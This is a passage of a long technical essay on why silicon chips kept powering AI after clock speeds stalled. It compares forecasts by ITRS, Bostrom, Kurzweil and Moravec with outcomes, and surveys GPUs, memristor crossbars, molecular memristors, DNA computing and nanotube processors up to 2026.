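In 2007 neither quantum computers nor molecular circuits were close to running a useful neural network. Silicon transistors were still shrinking, but chips had almost stopped getting faster because they produced too much heat. Yet silicon chips did all the computation for training Llama 3 405B in 2024, which took about 80 million times as much as training AlexNet, the best-known neural network of 2012.

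### Why clock speeds stalled

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same proportion. A circuit that switches f times a second uses power of about

P = CV²f,

where V is the voltage and C the capacitance, the charge needed to raise the circuit by one volt. Making everything 30 per cent smaller cuts C by 30 per cent and V² by about half. The transistors also switch about 1.4 times as fast, and twice as many fit in the same area. These effects cancel, so each square centimetre of the new chip gives off no more heat than before.

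Under this rule, known as Dennard scaling, each generation of chips had more transistors and a higher clock speed, which is the number of steps a processor takes per second. Intel's Pentium ran at 66 megahertz in 1993, and the fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004.

Dennard scaling worked only while the supply voltage kept falling. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, which has to fall with the supply voltage. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and at room temperature this leakage can grow up to tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moores law* (2026) puts the practical minimum for the supply voltage at about 1 volt. Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate, and this leakage became significant once the layer was less than seven atoms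 thick.

The table shows what one generation of shrinking does with and without a falling voltage.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Clock speed | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1 |
| Energy per switch | ×0.35 | ×0.7 | ×0.7 |
| Heat per area | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 |

Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) reports that since 2005 designers have used their extra transistors mainly to add processor cores. Shape of Code dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when manufacturers also switched to a hafnium-based insulator, which reduced leakage through the gate but did not restore the scaling. An H100 runs at less than 2 gigahertz, about half the clock speed planned for the cancelled Pentium.

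The last column of the table shows why adding cores alone could not solve the problem. Even at a fixed clock speed, heat per area rises by 40 per cent a generation, so part of the chip must stay switched off. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues calculated that multicore chips would run common parallel programs only 7.9 times as fast by 2024. AI programs sped up far more than that because their arithmetic is uniform enough for engineers to build specialized chips for it.

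### What the industry's planners expected

Chip makers in the US, Europe and East Asia coordinated their research through the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). *Emerging Research Devices* (2005), its chapter on possible successors to silicon CMOS, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's book of the same year. It says that none of the new technologies "is thought to have a real possibility of replacing silicon CMOS". The planners expected that from about 2020 chips would combine silicon with other devices, each doing jobs that silicon did badly.

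They also estimated what each technology might achieve by 2016.

| Technology | Shortest time per operation (seconds) | Energy per operation (joules) | Lowest cost per gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon CMOS | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | $10⁻¹¹ |
| Molecular | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻²⁰ | $10⁻¹² |
| Quantum | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻²¹ | $1,000 |

The ITRS time estimate for quantum computers is generous. It applies to tasks such as factoring, and ITRS based it on how long a classical machine would need for the same task.

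Silicon's price-performance, measured roughly as speed divided by cost, is about 33 times that of molecular gates and more than 300 million times that of quantum gates. The main attraction of molecular gates was that they would have used 400 times less energy than silicon.

However, the planners overestimated silicon's clock speed. An operation every 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds means 33 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors of 2016 ran at a little over 4 gigahertz. Correcting for this cuts silicon's lead over the projected molecular gates to about fourfold, though nobody was selling molecular gates in 2016.

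ITRS also asked its working group to rate how each device might compare with silicon, from 1 to 3 on each of eight criteria. A device that matched silicon on every criterion would score 16. Molecular logic scored 14.5. Carbon nanotubes and nanowires scored 19.5 and were the only logic devices the planners considered very promising.

Even so, ITRS recommended nanotubes mainly as a better material for the channel of an otherwise ordinary transistor. The reasoning came from Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*. They considered an idealised switch that represents a bit by the position of one electron and uses only Landauer's minimum energy, E = kT ln 2. From the uncertainty principle they derived its smallest size and shortest switching time:

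x = ħ / √(2mE) ≈ 1.5 nanometres,

t = ħ / E ≈ 0.04 picoseconds,

where m is the mass of an electron. About 4.7 × 10¹³ of these switches would fit on a square centimetre. If they all ran at full speed, they would give off nearly 4 million watts, and a fuller version of the model gives 5 to 10 million. The surface of the sun emits about 6,000 watts per square centimetre.

Laboratory cooling systems had removed 790 watts from a square centimetre of silicon, but Zhirnov and colleagues thought the practical limit was several hundred. The switches would therefore have to be spaced out or slowed down by a factor of thousands, whether their electrons moved through silicon, a nanotube or a small molecule. The ideal switch was also only six times smaller than the 9-nanometre transistor the industry planned for 2016, so another device that moved electrons could improve little on that transistor.

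Kurzweil's three-dimensional circuits would have made the heat problem worse. A solid block could in theory shed up to 10,000 watts per square centimetre, but every layer inside it generates heat. That heat can escape only through the surface or through cooling channels, which take up space. Refrigerating the chip doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses more energy than the colder switches save.

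Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata and the limits to binary logic scaling*, disputed both the size and heat limits. They pointed out that the size formula ignores the forces confining the electron, and that chemists had already made molecules with two stable states between which the charge moved only 0.6 nanometres. Against the heat limit, they relied on Landauer and Bennett's result that only erasing information has to release heat. In their simulations, a molecular circuit that kept its intermediate results and then undid its steps in reverse order gave off far less than kT ln 2.

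Lent and colleagues were right about the physics, but Zhirnov and colleagues had explicitly limited their paper to irreversible computing, the kind commercial chips do. Lent's group had tested its circuits only in metal prototypes at very low temperatures. It also agreed that heat was the central problem, estimating that ordinary molecular switches packed one nanometre apart and running at 100 gigahertz would produce 160,000 watts per square centimetre.

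In keeping with the heat limit, later AI chips became much faster without producing much more heat per area than planners had expected two decades earlier. The industry's 2001 roadmap projected 93 watts per square centimetre for 2016. An H100 draws 700 watts, some of which goes to its memory, and its processor measures 8.14 square centimetres, so the processor produces less than 86 watts per square centimetre.

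### The search for a new switch

In 2005 the US Semiconductor Industry Association launched the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to demonstrate a device that could replace the CMOS transistor "in the 2020 timeframe". *Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches* lists 13 research directions that led to the programme, starting with ways to represent a bit by something other than electric charge.

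The initiative's slides presented a good precedent, the switch from bipolar transistors to CMOS, as a guide to what might happen next. Large computers once used bipolar transistors, which were fast but consumed a lot of power even when idle. The heat they produced rose until manufacturers had to cool some machines with water. Around 1990 manufacturers began switching to CMOS, which was slower at first but produced much less heat. Kurzweil's list of technologies omits this switch, although it is one of the best examples of what he was describing. But CMOS was already mass-produced when manufacturers needed it, and in 2005 there was no comparable replacement for CMOS.

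In March 2008, the initiative's director told a committee of the US House of Representatives that new materials and structures could keep improving CMOS for ten to fifteen years (Welser 2008). He said the industry would need a new switch after that, and named molecular electronics among the candidates. Six companies funded the initiative, which involved about 60 professors at 25 universities.

The companies contributed a little over $5 million a year, in an industry with worldwide sales of $257 billion. Other public and private money also supported related research. Still, such a small contribution is hard to reconcile with Moravec's idea that a technology near its limits attracts the investment to replace it. Companies could earn far more in the short term by improving CMOS.

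After the first five-year agreement between the initiative and NIST ended, NIST said that research under the next one would also consider new circuit designs and devices that combine logic with memory. ITRS's *Beyond CMOS* (2015) still describes the alternatives to CMOS as being explored. By 2020 nobody had put a replacement into production.

### Graphics processors and AI chips

The hardware that AI needed was the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was developed for video games. Drawing a scene means doing the same short calculation for millions of points, so a GPU has hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data. While some calculations wait for data from memory, the units work on others.

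This design was well suited to the period after Dennard scaling ended. Two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and slower units can run at a lower voltage. Because energy per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage by 20 per cent saves 36 per cent of the energy. Matrix multiplication, unlike most programs, can use thousands of units at once.

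Before 2007, researchers using GPUs for science had to write their calculations as graphics operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its chips. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used GPUs to train a neural network with 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. For large networks, their program ran up to 70 times as fast as on an ordinary dual-core processor.

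AlexNet made the method famous. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained the network on 1.2 million photographs, using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards that cost about $500 each. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

Engineers then began to design chips for neural networks. In 2015 Google started using its Tensor Processing Unit, whose core is a grid of 65,536 multipliers. Each multiplier holds one weight and multiplies it by the inputs that move across the grid, and the products add up along each column. The layout is much like that of Likharev's crossbar, but with digital transistor circuits in place of molecules. The chip ran at only 0.7 gigahertz but performed 92 trillion operations a second. Nvidia added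 units for multiplying small matrices to its own chips in 2017.

Lower precision made room for more multipliers. Multiplying two n-bit numbers digit by digit takes n² one-bit products. The standard 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, so each multiplication needs 576 such products. A 16-bit format popular in AI has 8 significant bits and needs only 64.

High-bandwidth memory, which reached the market in 2015, stacks silicon memory chips and connects them with thousands of vertical wires. Bostrom had singled out chip stacking in a postscript of October 1998, because he thought the number of connections between chips was a bottleneck for neural networks. Even with stacking, memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. An H100 can read data from memory about 17 times as fast as a GTX 580, but in training it did about 800 times as many operations a second.

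### More chips and more money

Training AlexNet took an estimated 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on about 0.72 billion multiplications per image, 6 operations per multiplication, and 90 passes through 1.2 million images. The table compares this with Llama 3 405B's training compute.

| | AlexNet, 2012 | Llama 3 405B, 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 16,384 | 8,200 times |
| FLOP/s achieved per chip | 5 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 800 times |
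| Days of training on all chips | 5.5 | 67 | 12 times |
| Total FLOP | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 80 million times |

Of the 26 doublings between the two models, 13 came from using more chips, just under 10 from faster chips and the rest from longer training. But an H100 cost nearly 70 times as much as a GTX 580, so speed per dollar rose only about twelvefold. That figure somewhat understates the gain, because the H100's price includes features that a gaming card lacks.

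Smaller transistors explain little of the improvement in each chip. In a 2023 talk, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the speed of a single Nvidia GPU at running neural networks had increased about 1,000-fold in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more arithmetic at once, 2 to skipping zeros, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. Nvidia has an interest in stressing its own designs, and skipping zeros helps only some networks. The new designs also needed more transistors for their extra multipliers, and an H100 has about eleven times as many transistors as Nvidia's leading chip of 2012.

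Much of the growth came from AI catching up with other users of computers. AlexNet's two GPUs together achieved about 10¹² FLOP/s, less than the fastest supercomputer of 1997. Titan, a US government supercomputer that entered service in 2012, had 18,688 GPUs, more than Meta used for Llama 3 twelve years later. The hardware for much larger neural networks already existed, but AI researchers had neither the money nor a good enough reason to use it.

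Since then AI companies have built the largest machines themselves. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the leading system's performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing roughly equally. Each year, hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and power use doubled. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

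Computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and spending on it 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose by about 32 per cent a year. That rate doubles performance per dollar every two and a half years, which matches Epoch AI's long-run average. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 70 per cent of the growth in computing power and cheaper computation for 30 per cent. Using Epoch AI's 2026 figure for AI chips since 2023, 49 per cent a year, would raise the share of cheaper computation to 44 per cent, but higher spending would still account for most of the growth.

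Performance per watt improved 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips, so companies had to use more electricity to get most of the extra computing power.

### Checking the old forecasts

Bostrom's forecasts for supercomputers were good. By 2005, Blue Gene/L had met his lower target of 10¹⁴ operations a second. He expected machines to reach 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁷ in June 2016 but reached only 9.3 × 10¹⁶ on the standard test. In June 2018, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first to pass 10¹⁷ on that test, with 1.22 × 10¹⁷. Most of its speed came from 27,648 Nvidia GPUs.

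Bostrom was too optimistic when he relied on a manufacturer's plans. In August 2000 he wrote that IBM's Blue Gene would exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second and should be ready around 2005. Another IBM machine, Roadrunner, was the first computer to exceed that speed, in 2008.

The record speed also grew more slowly over time. It doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to 2005, every 17 months from then until Summit, and every 20 months from Summit to El Capitan, which reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in November 2024. AI machines grew much faster in the last period because companies kept spending more on them.

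He had also allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get such machines, but this was too cautious. In 2020, two years after Summit passed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, Microsoft announced a computer with 10,000 GPUs that it had built for OpenAI. Together, the GPUs could perform several times that many operations per second at the precision used in AI.

Kurzweil's dates depend on price, which makes them a better test of the trend argument. His fitted curve for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y is

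10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11).

The curve reaches 2 × 10¹⁶, his estimate for a human brain, in 2023. The table compares it with the peak speeds of three gaming cards at their launch prices, converted to dollars of 2001, the year he published the curve.

| Card and launch date | Price in 2001 dollars | FLOP/s per $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580, November 2010 | 400 | 4 × 10¹² (32-bit) | 2 × 10¹² |
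| RTX 4090, October 2022 | 950 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| RTX 5090, January 2025 | 1,110 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

Silicon was ahead of his curve in 2010, but it was behind by a factor of 26 in 2022 and by about 140 in 2025. Even at 4 bits, the lowest precision it supports, the RTX 5090 falls short of his 2023 target by a factor of 13. These figures overstate the hardware's performance per dollar, since they use theoretical peaks and leave out the cost of the rest of the computer. An H100 offers about a seventh as much computing power per dollar as the RTX 4090.

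The slowdown was worse than the table shows. At a constant 32-bit precision, performance per dollar doubled only about every 2.7 years between the first two cards, whereas Kurzweil had expected the doubling time to keep shrinking from 14 months in 2000.

Moravec set a target 200 times lower, and his prediction was much more accurate. He expected a computer costing about $1,000 to perform 10¹⁴ operations a second before 2030. In 2022, the RTX 4090 graphics card exceeded that speed at 16-bit precision and came close at 32-bit, although Moravec's price was for a whole computer.

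### What this means for the trend argument

Supporters of the trend argument can fairly point out that computing power kept growing. Bostrom had expected silicon technology in its existing form to reach its physical limit around 2007, about when clock speeds stalled. In 2000 he also noted that price-performance might diverge from processor speed. The two did diverge, and price-performance kept improving. AI hardware now relies on several of the chip improvements he listed in 1998, including extreme ultraviolet light for printing finer circuits. Someone who accepted his argument in 1998 would have predicted the computing power of 2018 better than someone who expected progress to end with Dennard scaling.

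Sceptics can reply that the explanation behind Kurzweil's forecast failed. He said a sixth technology would take over as silicon levelled off, and that growth would then speed up. No new technology took over, and growth in price-performance slowed to less than half its earlier rate. Much of the remaining growth came from specialisation and lower precision, which help neural networks but do little for most other programs. Lower precision also has a limit, since a format that has gone from 32 bits to 4 can be halved only twice more. Higher spending, the largest source of growth in AI's computing power, is not an improvement in price-performance.

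GPUs and stacked memory both use silicon transistors. Kurzweil could still answer that one of them is the sixth technology, and stacked memory is at least three-dimensional, as he predicted. But if a new arrangement of the same transistors counts as a new technology, almost any improvement would confirm his theory.

The sceptics have a stronger case against Kurzweil, because his dates required the growth to accelerate. Bostrom's and Moravec's predictions have held up well because they relied mainly on improvements to ordinary chips and hardly at all on a successor to silicon. Silicon is still improving, so their success doesn't show that a successor will arrive when it stops. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025, still using silicon CMOS transistors.

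## Molecular-scale devices since 2008

Crossbars eventually ran neural networks, but usually without molecules at the crossings. In 2008 Hewlett-Packard (HP) reported a titanium dioxide switch that could do much the same job as a rotaxane. Two members of the team, Dmitri Strukov and Duncan Stewart, had previously worked on molecular circuits.

### Hewlett-Packard's memristor

HP called its device a memristor, short for "memory resistor". The engineer Leon Chua had predicted one in 1971, arguing from symmetry that there should be a fourth basic circuit element besides the resistor, the capacitor and the inductor. Its resistance would depend on how much charge had passed through it.

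According to Chemistry World's *Titanium oxide film ends four-decade quest for basic circuit component*, the prototype memristor was a film of titanium dioxide five nanometres thick between platinum electrodes. One layer of the film was pure and had a very high resistance. The other conducted well because it had gaps where oxygen atoms were missing. According to Physics World's *Dawn of the memristor*, a voltage makes such gaps drift, which changes the resistance of the whole film.

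If the film has thickness D and the conducting layer has thickness w, the resistance is

R = R_on (w/D) + R_off (1 − w/D),

where R_on and R_off are the resistances of a fully conducting and a fully pure film. In HP's model the boundary between the layers moves at a speed proportional to the current. If R_off is much larger than R_on and the film starts out pure, a charge q changes the resistance to

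R(q) ≈ R_off (1 − μR_on q / D²),

where μ measures how easily the gaps move. Because of the D² term, the effect is a million times stronger in a film a thousand times thinner, which is why it had been easy to overlook in larger components. The gaps stay in place when the voltage ends, so the device remembers its resistance.

HP first wanted to sell memristors as computer memory. In 2010 it formed a partnership with the Korean memory maker Hynix and hoped to have a product by 2013, but none appeared. HP then planned a new kind of computer, The Machine, around memristors, but the prototype it showed in 2017 used ordinary DRAM.

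### Multiplying in one step

Likharev's group had proposed using a crossbar of on-off molecular switches to multiply a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. Memristors suit this task better because each can hold many levels of conductance (the inverse of resistance).

Take a crossbar with two rows and two columns. The device where row 1 meets column 1 has a conductance of 30 microsiemens, and the one below it has 10. In column 2 the conductances are 20 and 40. The circuit applies 0.1 volts to row 1 and 0.2 volts to row 2. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents add up along each column wire (Kirchhoff's current law):

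I₁ = 0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 microamps,

I₂ = 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 10 microamps.

If 0.1 volts stands for 1 and 10 microsiemens stands for a weight of 1, the crossbar has multiplied the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4) by the list (1, 2) to produce (5, 10). A crossbar with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications, also in one step. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store a weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

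### Why the answer comes out wrong

If the device that should have 40 microsiemens ends up with 36, the second current falls to 9.2 microamps, an error of 8 per cent. In a longer sum, the errors of many devices partly cancel, but in a neural network the positive and negative products partly cancel too, so the error can remain just as large relative to the result.

Such errors are common because current in many oxide memristors flows through thin filaments, like those HP had suspected in its molecular switches, and a filament forms slightly differently each time. Larsh, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors*, put the precision of conventional devices below 6 bits.

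*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) notes that every analog chip has its own pattern of errors, so a network may need retraining, or at least fine-tuning, on the chip that will run it. Conductances also drift over time, and the chip may then need recalibrating. Moravec's idea of copying one robot's training into all the others would therefore work much better on digital hardware. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) proposes a system that decides for each input whether a particular chip can be trusted with it and sends doubtful cases elsewhere. The proposal has been tested only in simulation.

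Wires cause trouble as well, because they have resistance. In a column of n devices that each pass a current i, the voltage lost between the far end and the output is about

rin²/2,

where r is the resistance of the wire between neighbouring devices. With 1 ohm per stretch and 8 microamps per device, a column of 64 loses about 16 millivolts, or 8 per cent of a 0.2-volt signal. For a column of 256 the formula gives 0.26 volts, more than the whole signal. Designers can use wider wires or devices with lower conductance, or split a large matrix among several crossbars.

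Splitting a large crossbar into smaller ones limits the effect of wire resistance but makes the third problem, conversion, worse. The rest of a computer is digital, so a crossbar needs digital-to-analogue converters on its rows and analogue-to-digital converters on its columns, as *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) explains. A crossbar of n × n devices does n² multiplications but needs only about 2n conversions, so smaller crossbars need more conversions per multiplication.

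Ulmann and colleagues write that analogue-to-digital conversion can use more energy and chip area than the analogue computation itself, a problem engineers call the "ADC wall". They are more hopeful about circuits that solve matrix equations, where a converter of 4 to 8 bits is enough because the circuit can refine a rough answer in several rounds. A neural network with many layers can't refine its answer this way, and each layer passes its errors to the next.

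Training is harder still, because memristors are slow to write and wear out. Calculating the changes also requires accurate values from every layer, so the converters are needed again. Ulmann and colleagues describe an alternative called equilibrium propagation, in which the circuit settles once by itself and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference in voltage across its own device, which avoids sending error signals back through the network. However, the large chips built so far mainly run networks trained elsewhere. These chips could still be valuable, since running a network can account for more than 90 per cent of its total energy and cost.

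### What the chips have achieved

Wan, Kubendran and colleagues built NeuRRAM, one of the most versatile memristor chips, and described it in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (2022). It has 48 crossbars of 256 × 256 devices, about 3 million in all. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* notes that the crossbars also work in reverse, with inputs on the columns, which performs one of the multiplications that training needs. According to *A review of memristor*, NeuRRAM correctly identified 99 per cent of handwritten digits in a standard test, 84.7 per cent of spoken commands and 85.7 per cent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object. This was about as accurate as software with 4-bit weights, though ordinary networks can exceed 99 per cent on CIFAR-10.

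IBM's HERMES chip of 2023 used phase-change memory, in which heating turns a material from a crystal that conducts well into a glass that conducts badly. *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* reports that the chip performs 63.1 trillion operations per second, at 9.76 trillion per joule. Those figures apply to a fast, less accurate mode. In its high-precision mode, HERMES performs about 2.5 trillion operations per joule, slightly fewer than an H100's theoretical peak of 2.8 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

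*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's largest demonstration, a speech recogniser with 45 million weights stored in more than 140 million phase-change devices on five chips. The chips avoid converters between layers by representing numbers as pulse lengths. A crossbar collects charge in proportion to each pulse's length and the device's conductance, and the total sets the length of the pulse it sends to the next crossbar.

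The chips handled about 99 per cent of the network's operations and reached 98.1 per cent of the original software's accuracy without retraining. This is good evidence that retraining for each chip is not always necessary. But the chips got about 9.2 per cent of words wrong, nearly a quarter more than the software's roughly 7.5 per cent. Ambrogio and colleagues also left one small layer in software because it was too sensitive to errors.

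The chip's best efficiency was 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Earlier simulations had predicted systems 40 to 140 times as efficient as the best GPUs. The measured figure is only about four times the H100's 8-bit peak, and it comes from a test chip without the digital processors and extra memory that a product would need. Nvidia's newer GPU, the B200, announced in 2024, has a theoretical peak of about 9 trillion operations per joule with 4-bit numbers.

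Some newer designs use the crossbar for only part of the network. *A mixed-precision memristor and SRAM compute-in-memory AI processor*, published in 2025, describes a chip that divides a network among memristors, transistor-based memory and small digital units, according to how sensitive each part is to error. The chip reached 28.6 trillion operations per joule when running a compact network designed for phones on ImageNet photographs.

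In 2026 HP's former partner, now called SK hynix, made a memristor chip with the start-up TetraMem and the University of Southern California. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* reports a peak of 21.3 trillion operations per joule. Each memristor stores only slightly more than 2 bits, so the chip uses a second set to compensate for errors in the first. The chip ran a 36,000-parameter network that detects whether a picture contains a person. It was right 80.36 per cent of the time, as good as the 4-bit software version. The demonstration used six of the chip's ten processing units, and Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has shown all ten working at once.

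TetraMem is also closer than most companies to selling a chip. Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026) reported in May that TSMC had manufactured TetraMem's MLX200, with samples due later in the year. According to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026), the company finished designing the MLX300 in October, and the chip will hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights. It is intended for audio, vision and small language models, with a target efficiency of 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule.

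SciTechDaily's 2026 article *Scientists Develop a Groundbreaking Chip That Operates at Brain-Like Speed* describes a Chinese phase-change chip that reconstructs the folded surface of a brain up to 478 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, a general-purpose GPU from 2020. Compared with digital chips designed for similar calculations, which is a fairer test, it was 4 to 36 times as fast and used 12 to 25 times less power. These are still good results, but the task is narrow, and they give little indication of how the chip would run a language model.

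Large language models are a poor match for these chips because every weight needs its own devices. Llama 3 405B would need 45,000 chips at the density of IBM's speech recogniser, or more than 6,000 MLX300s. Three H100s have enough memory to hold all its weights at 4 bits each. A digital chip can also load a different model in minutes.

Chips with crossbars above silicon transistors arrived within the 10 to 20 years that Likharev and Strukov had estimated. But HERMES performs only about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second per square centimetre, more than two million times fewer than the 10²⁰ they had hoped for.

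### Molecular memristors and DNA

In *Linear symmetric self-selecting 14-bit kinetic molecular memristors*, Sharma, Rath and colleagues (2024) reported a molecular crossbar device that was more robust than earlier ones and had 16,520 distinct conductance levels, or 14 bits. The work came from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, and Stanley Williams, who had led HP's memristor project, was a co-author.

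The molecule is a ruthenium atom held by organic groups that can take up extra electrons. Two negatively charged ions accompany each molecule. Larsh and colleagues describe how a film of these molecules, 60 nanometres thick, stores a number:

1. At first, neighbouring molecules share their extra electrons unequally, and the film conducts badly.
2. A pulse of 0.9 volts lasting 80 billionths of a second shifts some of the ions. A few pairs of molecules then share their electrons equally and conduct better, and the ions settle into positions that hold them in that state.
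3. Each further pulse converts a little more of the film. After 16,520 pulses all of it has changed.
4. Pulses of the opposite voltage reverse the process in equally small steps.
5. A reading voltage of 0.2 volts or less leaves the ions where they are.

No filament forms, which helps explain why the steps are so even. Larsh and colleagues report that the device lasts for 10¹² write cycles, compared with at most ten for the rotaxane memory.

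Sharma and colleagues built a 64 × 64 crossbar that multiplied a list of numbers by a matrix in one step and used 460 times less energy than digital computers. The signal was more than 73 decibels above the noise, which by the usual formula corresponds to about 12 bits of accuracy. Their main demonstration was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The transform uses the same kind of matrix calculation as a neural network layer, but the demonstration doesn't show how accurately the hardware would run a whole network.

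Although these devices are molecular in composition, each is about a micrometre across and contains about a million molecules. Even with 14 bits each and no space between them, they would store about 80 times fewer bits per square centimetre than the rotaxane crossbar had crossings. Larsh and colleagues cite a projected writing energy below 100 attojoules (10⁻¹⁶ joules) for a cell 10 nanometres wide. The measured energy is 0.19 nanojoules (190 million attojoules), and shrinking the area to that of the smaller cell, with no other change, would reduce it only to about 16,000 attojoules.

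The IISc group said in *Neuromorphic platform presents huge leap forward in computing efficiency* that it was working on an integrated chip. In November 2026, Larsh and colleagues published a simulation for designing larger circuits. It matches the measured conductance of real devices to within 1 per cent over a full cycle of 33,040 pulses, so it should be useful, but the researchers trained their neural network in software.

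DNA, another of Kurzweil's candidates, is far too slow for this work. In 1994 Leonard Adleman took about a week in the laboratory to find a route through seven points using DNA. Later circuits use strand displacement, in which one strand of DNA pushes another off a matching partner and the freed strand triggers the next reaction. The concentration of a strand can represent a number, and Ulmann and colleagues note that such reactions can add, subtract and multiply. But in 2011 a strand-displacement circuit at Caltech needed six to ten hours to find the square root of a 4-bit number. An H100 at the speed Meta achieved would do about 10¹⁹ operations in that time. Vast numbers of molecules can react at once, but the reactions are slow because the molecules have to drift through liquid to meet. Ulmann and colleagues recommend biological computing for tasks inside living systems, such as sensing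 chemicals or controlling a therapy, where speed matters less.

### Nanotubes and atom-thin materials

Carbon nanotubes made more progress as transistors. In 2013 Max Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford built the first complete nanotube computer, with 178 transistors. It had a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different step if the result is negative. Repeating this instruction is enough to run any program, given enough memory. The machine could switch between counting and sorting numbers, and it worked on one bit at a time at about 1,000 steps per second. The team burned out metallic nanotubes, as IBM had done in 2001, and designed the circuits so that misplaced tubes would not cause logic errors.

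By 2019 Shulaker's group, now at MIT, had built a 16-bit nanotube processor with more than 14,000 transistors, which ran a program that printed a greeting. The group found that metallic tubes do much more harm in some combinations of logic gates than in others. By avoiding the sensitive combinations, the group could design circuits that tolerated one metallic tube in 10,000 instead of one in 100 million. In 2020 the group made nanotube transistors in two commercial silicon factories, an important step for a material that Likharev and Strukov had thought nobody could place accurately.

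In 2024, a team at Peking University built the first nanotube chip designed specifically for neural networks. The chip was a miniature version of Google's Tensor Processing Unit, with 3,000 transistors in a grid of nine small processing units, and it worked with 2-bit numbers. A network using it classified handwritten digits with up to 88 per cent accuracy, well below what LeNet-5 had achieved in 1998.

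The other main candidate for a transistor's channel is molybdenum disulphide, which forms sheets three atoms thick. The gate can easily switch off a channel that thin, so the transistor could in principle be shorter than a silicon one. In 2025 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a 32-bit processor with 5,900 such transistors. The previous record for atom-thin materials was 156. To save transistors, the processor adds numbers one bit at a time, so a 32-bit addition takes 32 steps, or about 32 milliseconds at its clock speed of 1 kilohertz.

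The table compares these processors with a B200, which has 208 billion transistors.

| Processor | Material | Transistors | Times as many in a B200 | Doublings behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2013 | nanotubes | 178 | 1.2 billion | 30 |
| MIT, 2019 | nanotubes | 14,000 | 15 million | 24 |
| Peking University, 2024 | nanotubes | 3,000 | 69 million | 26 |
| Fudan University, 2025 | molybdenum disulphide | 5,900 | 35 million | 25 |

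Between 2013 and 2019 the number of nanotube transistors in a processor rose nearly 80-fold, compared with eightfold at the pace of Moore's law. Supporters can fairly say that the new materials are catching up quickly and can borrow the silicon industry's methods, but the share of devices that work also has to rise. The Fudan group reported that 99.77 per cent of its test inverters worked, which is excellent for a laboratory. At that rate, however, only one in ten circuits with a thousand inverters each would be free of faults.

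### Nanotube memory, 3D XPoint and the forecast for 2020

Memory seemed an easier first market, since a memory chip repeats one simple cell and can include spare cells. The American company Nantero, founded in 2001, developed a memory called NRAM from a thin mesh of nanotubes. One voltage pulse pulls tubes into contact, which lowers the resistance, and another shakes them apart. Fujitsu licensed the technology in 2016 and planned to sell chips by the end of 2018. It later postponed them, and NRAM still does not appear to be on the general market.

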